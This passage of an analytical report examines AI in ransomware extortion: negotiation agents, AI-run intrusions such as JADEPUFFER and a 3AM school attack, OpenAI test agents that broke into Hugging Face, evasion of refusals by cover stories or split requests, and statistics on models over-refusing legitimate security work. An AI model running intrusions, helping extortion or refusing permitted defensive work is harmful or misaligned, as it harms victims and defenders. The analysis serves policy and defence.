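This example is less reassuring about extortion than about hacking. A gang with more victims than it can deal with could handle more of them by using a model to read each victim's files and draft the messages. SentinelOne expected gangs to adopt such negotiation agents within one to two years, as part of the control panels that affiliates use. The agents would have adjustable tone and work in several languages. SentinelOne also described automated calling platforms that use AI to pressure victims.

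RUSI expects few criminals to adopt AI agents unless their existing methods become much less profitable. That decline may already be happening, since the share of Coveware's clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Uren describes two ways gangs are responding to falling payment rates for stolen data. A hacking campaign linked to the INC and Lynx groups used AI to break into more organisations, while FulcrumSec uses AI to press each victim harder.

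A simple formula shows the difference:

income = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

If a gang attacks 100 organisations a year, 20% of them pay, and the average payment is $300,000, it makes $6 million. If the share who pay falls to 15%, its income drops to $4.5 million. To get back to $6 million, it could attack about 133 organisations, as INC and Lynx might, or raise the average payment to $400,000, as FulcrumSec might. Counts of AI-assisted break-ins cover only the number of victims, so they can't be used to tell whether AI has made negotiation more profitable.

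### More attacks, but no sign of better pay

The clearest official warning of an increase came after the SentinelOne and RUSI assessments. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

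This fits the view that AI speeds up existing crimes, but suggests the effect can be large. The statement covers cyberattacks in general, so it does not show how many led to ransom demands or whether the attackers used a model to negotiate.

*The 'year of AI'* (Allison, 2026) reports an earlier warning from Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of cyber operations at the FBI, that ransomware was evolving with AI and becoming readily available on the dark web. Kaiser's experience gives the warning some weight, but she now works for Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, and an expert's warning does not establish how common AI-assisted extortion is.

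Payments were falling before the autumn rise. In the Semperis surveys, the share of organisations that paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that ransom demands and payments also fell in the larger Sophos survey, while the cost of recovery rose.

The latest Semperis rate is still three times the 19% that Coveware reported. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures count different things. For example, an organisation that suffers three attacks and has a 26% chance of paying after each has about a 60% chance of paying at least once. Many of the organisations Semperis surveyed had been attacked several times, while Coveware's clients all had professional help.

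These trends give no sign that AI has made extortion pay better overall, though AI may have slowed a decline caused by better backups or more determined victims. The surveys are also too early to show the effects of the autumn rise. The research firm Vanson Bourne carried out the interviews in the first quarter of the year, according to Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026).

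### Successful break-ins that earned little

#### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026 Sysdig published its findings on JADEPUFFER, the operation that kept no keys to unlock its victim's files. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called it "agentic ransomware", meaning that a language model chose and carried out the steps. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* reports that the operator broke into a server, collected login details, moved to another target, encrypted a database and destroyed data without a person at the keyboard.

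RUSI disputes that the operation was fully automatic. It says a person directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage. The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone could have set up and supervised the attack without typing the commands.

Either way, JADEPUFFER failed at extortion, because the payment address in its note was an example from Bitcoin's documentation. Uren adds that the note's email address did not appear in threat intelligence databases or victims' forums. A professional negotiator would therefore have found no record of the sender keeping a promise. RUSI thinks an established brand provides such a record, among other things.

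An experienced extortionist would probably have noticed the missing keys and the wrong address before sending a demand. These mistakes are easy to fix, so JADEPUFFER is better evidence about the people who ran it in July 2026 than about the limits of language models.

#### The Mexican and Ethiopian cases

The lone hackers in the Mexican and Ethiopian cases also found it easier to break in than to get paid. According to Uren, the hacker in the Mexican case breached the nine agencies within weeks, and the one in the Ethiopian case partly automated the attacks.

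Uren does not describe their demands or any replies from victims, so it is unclear whether they negotiated badly, chose victims who would not pay or never made a credible threat. He contrasts them with FulcrumSec and DragonForce, which have track records as extortionists. A track record helps because a victim has to believe both that the attacker will carry out the threat and that paying will stop it.

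AI-assisted extortion probably fails less often than public cases suggest. Victims who pay to keep a theft secret have little reason to announce it, and clumsy attacks are more likely to leave evidence for researchers to find. The cases do show that a criminal can use a capable model to break into many networks and still fail to collect a ransom.

#### The 3AM attack on schools

Established gangs can also partly automate their attacks. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware operation who broke into one UK school and then reached others. Bitdefender, the security company that investigated, concluded that a person ran some parts of the attack and that a language model probably handled others by reading each result and trying again.

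Its main evidence was timing. Across nine retries, the attacker sent the next command after 40 to 101 seconds, whether it was a small correction or a complete rewrite. A person would probably take longer over a rewrite. The attacker took several minutes to move on to a new task, as though someone was reading the results and deciding what to do next. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model writing from memory.

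Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between the model and the schools' network. It presents its account of how the person and the model divided the work as an interpretation of the behaviour.

This evidence is about the break-in and cannot show who set a ransom or wrote to the schools. Bitdefender's three categories of AI attack are similarly limited to models that write malware, models that help people build tools, and models that run an intrusion. A gang that broke in without AI and then used a model to value files and negotiate would not fit any of them.

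Reply times could still help show whether an attacker is using a model. If an attacker answers a long legal argument about as quickly as a one-line question, a model may be writing the replies. Responders would have to allow for prepared text, several negotiators working in shifts and deliberate delays, so timing alone would rarely be enough to tell.

### What a sound measure would need

#### A definition for each task

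A useful count would record each task separately, since a gang might use a model for one task and not another. It would also specify what evidence is enough to show that a model was used. The table gives a suggested standard of evidence for the tasks in an extortion attempt.

| Task | Strong evidence of a model | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stolen files | Requests and answers in a provider's records or the attacker's own | A quick or detailed description of the files |
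| Setting the ransom | A record of the model's estimate and the demand that followed | A demand that matches the victim's finances |
| Writing the demand | A draft in the attacker's account that matches the message sent | Fluent English |
| Answering the victim | The victim's reply in a prompt, followed by the model's advice | Fast or repetitive replies |

Anthropic already separates some of these issues in ARiES, its scoring system for criminals and other attackers who use Claude. The score combines the threat the attacker poses, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Scoring the contribution separately means that a dangerous criminal's request for a simple translation isn't mistaken for an attack that the model ran. But Claude grades the attacker's technical sophistication, and a provider usually can't see whether the victim paid.

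#### A known total

Researchers would also need a complete set of attacks, such as every extortion case that several response firms handled in a year. They should count attacks rather than organisations and include those that ended without a payment. Leak sites are a poor substitute because gangs have less reason to list victims who paid quickly.

Many cases would remain uncertain, and the researchers should report them as such. Suppose that of 100 negotiations, ten contain strong evidence that the attacker used a model, 20 contain strong evidence that a person did all the work, and 70 could be either. The share involving a model is then somewhere between 10% and 80%. Counting all the uncertain cases as AI would give 80%, and leaving them out would give 33% (ten of 30), but either figure alone would hide how little the researchers knew.

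#### Payments with and without a model

To test whether AI makes extortion pay better, researchers should compare the average amount taken per victim, counting those who refused as zero. An average that covers only the victims who paid could rise even as the gang's income fell. If a gang followed a model's advice to double its demands and only a third as many victims paid, the average payment would double but the gang would earn a third less.

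One way to estimate a model's effect on income is to follow a gang before and after it starts using the model, alongside similar gangs that don't use one. If the gang's average income per victim rises by $20,000 while that of the others rises by $15,000, the model would explain at most the $5,000 difference. This assumes that the gangs' incomes would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the gang using the model also began attacking richer companies.

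A study of whether victims pay more often when the attacker uses a model would have to be large. If 20% pay without a model and 30% pay with one, researchers would need about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,090 in each. GuidePoint had 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would need nearly 19 years to collect enough cases to detect the smaller difference, even if exactly half involved a model and it could always tell which. Several firms would therefore have to pool their records.

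## Should a chatbot help with a ransom negotiation?

Providers have to decide which requests their chatbots should answer, though no one has yet measured whether AI makes extortion more profitable. One argument for helping victims is that some lack the money or time to hire a professional negotiator. Nearly three-quarters of the victims in Nord Security's leaked transcripts negotiated without one. A small firm that cannot afford a professional may face a deadline two or three days away and a criminal who may have negotiated dozens of ransoms.

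James Turgal, the Optiv adviser, therefore wants victims to use AI. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) makes a broader case for security teams. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products. His "safety penalty" is the time defenders lose when a model's safeguards block legitimate work. Attackers who use unrestricted models avoid this delay.

Small victims can also call the police or a national cyber agency, and the No More Ransom project, which Europol supports, offers free decryption tools for some kinds of ransomware. A chatbot that won't discuss an offer can still refer victims to these services, but victims cannot count on any of them to write the next reply to the attacker.

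### What an impostor would gain

A chatbot usually cannot tell a victim from an attacker posing as one. The risk of impostors is a weak reason to refuse to draft a victim's replies, because an extortionist posing as the victim would receive a message written against his own interests. But it is a strong reason for caution about drafting ransom demands or valuing stolen files, because an extortionist posing as a trainer may receive a demand he can send.

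Advice on how victims bargain could also inform attackers. Established gangs learn little from it, because they have records of their own past negotiations and leaked chats are public. Predictable advice is a more serious problem. If many victims consulted the same chatbot and it always told them to offer 40% of the demand, a gang could learn this by asking it and raise its opening demands. Choosing at random between a high and a low counteroffer, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would help, because an attacker who knew the odds still could not predict the next offer. Good advice also depends on facts the attacker may not know, such as whether the backups work.

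### How much a refusal achieves

Bianco thinks refusals do little to stop attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. He names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, and says such models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once justified using stricter ones.

Criminals still go to some trouble to use commercial models. Several attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to reach Claude. They may partly have wanted free computing, which is one reason open-weight models are not a perfect substitute. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), so running it privately takes expensive hardware. A refusal may therefore hinder a lone beginner considerably but have almost no effect on a rich gang. The effect also depends on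 what the attacker asked for.

Refusing to explain double extortion or common pressure tactics does almost nothing to hinder criminals, because this information is public. Answering also gives the provider little chance to detect a criminal, since students, journalists and victims ask the same questions.

A chatbot that refuses to write a ransom demand to a real company withholds some help, mostly from beginners and people who don't write the victim's language well. The provider can also learn a lot from the request. If it names the target, the provider could warn the company or tell the police.

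**Analysis of stolen data.** Refusing this task can probably deny a gang more help than refusing any other, because people take so long to read thousands of documents. A determined gang also has the most reason to run its own model for this task, as TITAN says it does. A chatbot may be able to tell from the files who the victim is, but not who is uploading them.

A provider sees a suspicious user's first request whether or not the chatbot answers, and can investigate the account either way. Continuing to answer lets it watch what he does next, which it can't do if he moves to a private model. The later messages in GTG-2002 were valuable evidence, but by then the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations. Continuing to serve an extortionist makes sense only if investigators are already watching him and can stop him quickly. No provider appears to have published how many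 extortionists it caught by continuing to answer them.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a more systematic way to weigh requests. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. They rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
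- how much expertise the answer would require
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A company can then choose its own rule for combining the ratings. The strictest example rule allows a request only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate.

The framework would need some changes to work for extortion. The expertise rating is meant to identify help that a user could not easily get elsewhere, but searching 50,000 emails for something embarrassing takes time rather than expertise. A rating for labour saved would measure this kind of help better. The defensive rating measures improvements in security, so a counteroffer that saved a victim $100,000 might score close to zero. Under the strictest rule, the chatbot would then refuse to write it.

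### Over-refusal in security work

Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots refuse to help ransomware victims. The closest evidence comes from technical security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI (2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers treated every refusal as a mistake because the students had permission for this work.

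The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused most often when students wanted to secure a system's settings (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and never refused requests to analyse logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But these words alone predicted refusals poorly. Software that used a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them much better, which suggests that refusals depended on a request's general resemblance to an attack. A victim who describes a ransom demand and pastes in the note could easily trigger a refusal for the same reason.

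Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Another possible explanation is that people mention permission mainly when a request looks suspicious, although a follow-up with reworded requests suggested that the claim itself was part of the cause. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request contained both a claim of permission and a suspicious word, but judging by the published percentages, only about ten requests contained both.

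The researchers detected refusals by using software to search the answers for phrases such as "I'm unable to". When three of them checked a sample of 200 answers, the software had marked 100 as refusals, but a majority of the three agreed on only 70. They concluded that their reported refusal rates were upper bounds, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Their figures imply that the software wrongly marked 35 answers in the sample and missed five refusals. Missed refusals matter more in the full set, where the software left nearly 90% of answers unmarked, compared with half of the sample. If 35% of the marked answers in the full set were wrongly marked and 5% of the unmarked ones were refusals, the errors would almost exactly cancel out.

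All three models date from 2024, but a more recent case suggests the problem remains. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had first tried an unnamed model from a leading American developer.

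Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. Bianco says the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, but not by how long. The students' requests about logs were all answered, so whether a model helps may depend more on what the user pastes in than on the task. Hugging Face also had the staff and equipment to change models during an attack, which a small ransomware victim almost certainly would not have.

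Campbell and colleagues want safety tests to measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful help. Some already do, including FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark that also came from Scale AI. A similar test for ransom negotiations would be fairly cheap to run, because researchers could use invented companies and messages.

### Four ways to tell the sides apart

A chatbot could try to separate victims from extortionists in four main ways, and each would sometimes fail in both directions.

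| Method | Could wrongly refuse | Could wrongly help |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | An honest user whose explanation resembles a known trick | A criminal with a plausible cover story |
| Evidence in the conversation | A victim who pastes in a real threat or malicious code | An attacker who has the same messages and files |
| Verified account | A small firm with no time to apply | A dishonest professional or someone using a stolen key |
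| Help limited to defensive steps | A victim who needs a counteroffer | An attacker who wants to know what victims will do next |

#### Stated purpose

The GTG-2002 operator falsely claimed to be doing authorised testing while causing serious harm, and in the student competition an honest explanation backfired. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another for exactly the same actions because the introductory wording was different. They conclude that refusals should depend on a request's technical content.

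That goes too far for ransom negotiations. If a user admits to having stolen the files, the chatbot has very good evidence that it shouldn't help. A claim of innocence deserves less weight because criminals have an obvious reason to make it.

#### Evidence in the conversation

A ransom note and the attacker's messages don't prove that a user is the victim, because the attacker has them too and may also have access to the victim's accounts. The most useful evidence is often which side the requested message would help. Helping a user answer a threat is much safer than helping them make one, even if the chatbot can't tell who the user is.

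This works less well when someone divides a crime into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework judges requests one at a time and would miss the pattern. To catch it, the provider needs to look across conversations, which means storing and examining more of what real victims tell it.

#### Verified accounts

Verification lets a provider rely on more than what users say about themselves. But according to Самусенко, even verified specialists complain that the same request may get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days.

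Models can make some use of permissions that the surrounding software supplies. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents take account of such information, including whether a caller has logged in and what they may do. In a sample of 500 correct refusals from ten models, an AI judge found that 71.8% cited the lack of permission, 10% had an unrelated reason and the rest were unclear. Because the sample includes only correct refusals, it does not measure how often agents turned away someone with permission.

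An identity check does not guarantee good conduct either. The negotiation executives whom investigators suspect of close ties to ShinyHunters might well pass one.

#### Defensive steps only

A chatbot could help a victim preserve evidence, look for a free decryption tool, prepare questions for an insurer and ask the attacker for proof, while declining to suggest a price. Linder and colleagues favour such partial answers when a full answer would be risky. But when a victim is drafting a reply, a partial answer withholds a lot of help to avoid a small risk, because extortionists have little use for well-written counteroffers to their own demands.

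Partial help suits the riskier requests better. A chatbot could write a practice demand for an invented company but refuse to insert real stolen records. It could identify whose personal data a set of files contains without ranking the files by how much harm their publication would do. An attacker could still use that identification, but would have to work out which files were most damaging without the chatbot's help.

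### Is it harmful to help a victim pay?

Some people would object to a chatbot helping victims pay a ransom even if it could always tell who was a victim. The payment funds the gang's next attack and encourages others to try the same crime, so much of the harm falls on later victims rather than on the one who benefits from paying.

Refusing can also hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as patients whose hospital has lost access to their records. The FBI does not support paying ransoms, but in a 2019 public notice it recognised that executives whose business cannot function will consider every option to protect their staff, customers and shareholders.

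Paying for a decryption key is easier to defend than paying attackers not to publish stolen files. A key usually works and may restore an essential service, while a promise to delete the files is worth much less to the victim. Both payments support crime equally.

Helping victims negotiate can increase or reduce what gangs earn. Suppose 20 of 100 victims each pay $400,000, or $8 million in total. If chatbots negotiate the price down to $300,000 but lead ten more victims to pay, the gangs collect $9 million. This is a serious concern because models nearly always reached a deal in the bargaining tests. A responsible chatbot would ask about backups, free decryption tools and sanctions before discussing a price, and would treat ending the talks without paying as a normal result.

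### Official advice and sanctions

American and British authorities advise against paying a ransom, but neither country generally forbids it. Payment is illegal if the recipient is under sanctions. In the United States, a victim can face a civil penalty even if it did not know the gang was sanctioned.

The US Treasury's sanctions office warned in a 2021 advisory that companies that help victims pay, such as insurers and incident response firms, can also break sanctions rules. The office treats a prompt and complete report to law enforcement as a significant reason for leniency. Victims can apply for a licence to pay, but the office's default is to refuse.

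The advisory predates ChatGPT and does not explain how the rules would apply to a chatbot. An AI agent that sent cryptocurrency to a gang would look much more like a participant in the payment than a chatbot that corrected the victim's English. Either could help a victim gather the facts its lawyer needs for a sanctions check. They should not declare a payment safe just because the gang's name is missing from a sanctions list, since gangs change their names and affiliates move between gangs.

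### The UK's planned ban

On December 3, 2026, the British government confirmed that it will ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The ban would cover schools, councils, hospitals, power stations and transport hubs, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). It is not yet law, but the government plans to include it in the National Security Bill.

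Medium and large organisations will also have to report attacks within 72 hours of discovering them and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). An earlier proposal would have made victims not covered by the payment ban tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that breached sanctions. The new announcement does not mention this check, and victims will disclose payments only after making them. Payments that breach sanctions are already illegal, but British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

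Dan Jarvis, the security minister, argues that the ban will make criminals hesitate before attacking essential services. Experts doubt that a partial ban would affect whom gangs attack, because most gangs choose targets opportunistically. The government will not publish a full list of infrastructure operators, for security reasons. Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who don't know which victims it covers, but got no answer.

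This objection is stronger for infrastructure suppliers than for hospitals or schools, which any attacker can recognise. Even an opportunistic gang has to decide which victims are worth negotiating with. The ban could discourage it from spending time on a school, though perhaps only after the school's systems had stopped working.

The Cabinet Office calls the ban the first of its kind. It would be unusual in covering a whole country's public sector as well as private infrastructure, but North Carolina and Florida already forbid many of their public bodies from paying ransoms.

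The government also plans to spend £90 million on access to expert cyber services for small and medium-sized businesses. This could weaken the argument that small victims have only a chatbot to turn to, provided help arrives before the attacker's deadline.

If the bill passes, a chatbot that helped a council arrange a payment would be helping it break the law. The announcement includes no ban on communicating with attackers, so a council might still want help asking what they took or delaying them while technicians restored its systems. The chatbot would need to find out early what sort of organisation it was advising. With some infrastructure operators, only the user would know whether the payment ban applied, because the government will notify those operators without publishing their names.

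### Who should be liable when a chatbot helps an extortionist?

An extortionist is responsible for a ransom demand even if a chatbot wrote it. But victims can rarely recover their losses from an anonymous criminal, often in another country, so they may seek compensation from the company that supplied the model.

A reasonable argument for making providers pay for the harm is that they design the safeguards and can watch for misuse across many accounts, while victims can do neither. Providers that never had to pay would also have less reason to spend money on prevention.

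Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution, would encourage providers to refuse legitimate requests. Suppose a provider earns five cents from a conversation and would owe $500,000 if the user was an extortionist. It would lose money on average by answering if more than one user in ten million were an extortionist. The provider would owe nothing to the victims it turned away, so it would have no liability for their losses to weigh against this risk.

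A duty to take reasonable precautions would be fairer. A provider might be liable if it ignored an obvious extortion campaign or left a known offender's account open, but not merely because a criminal used its model to write a polite letter. Courts could compare the provider's safeguards with those of similar companies and consider how much the model's answer contributed to the crime. For open-weight models, the duty would have to focus on what the developer decides before release, while it still controls the model.

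No law in force in the United States appears to deal specifically with chatbot-assisted extortion, and no court appears to have held a developer liable for a customer's ransom demand. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering terrorists the same services as everyone else. AI providers could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker if their model had set the ransom and written the threat, since the social media companies only carried what others wrote. For the same reason, it is unsettled whether Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over their users' content, covers text that a model generates.

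Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that the harm was unforeseeable. A provider sued over a ransom demand would therefore probably blame the criminal customer.

The Hugging Face attack may lead to a clearer ruling on what precautions developers owe to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That case concerns agents under OpenAI's control, so a win for the state would not settle whether a provider is liable for a customer's crime. A post-mortem on the attack for security executives also treats liability as an open question, according to *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation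 SANS.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A criminal's part in the harm does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability.

The directive would rarely help the organisation that received the ransom demand. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot recover the cost of losing data used for professional purposes. A patient who suffered medically recognised psychological harm after an extortionist published her records might have a claim, but she would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Causation would be difficult to show if the extortionist already had the records and could have threatened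 to publish them without a chatbot.
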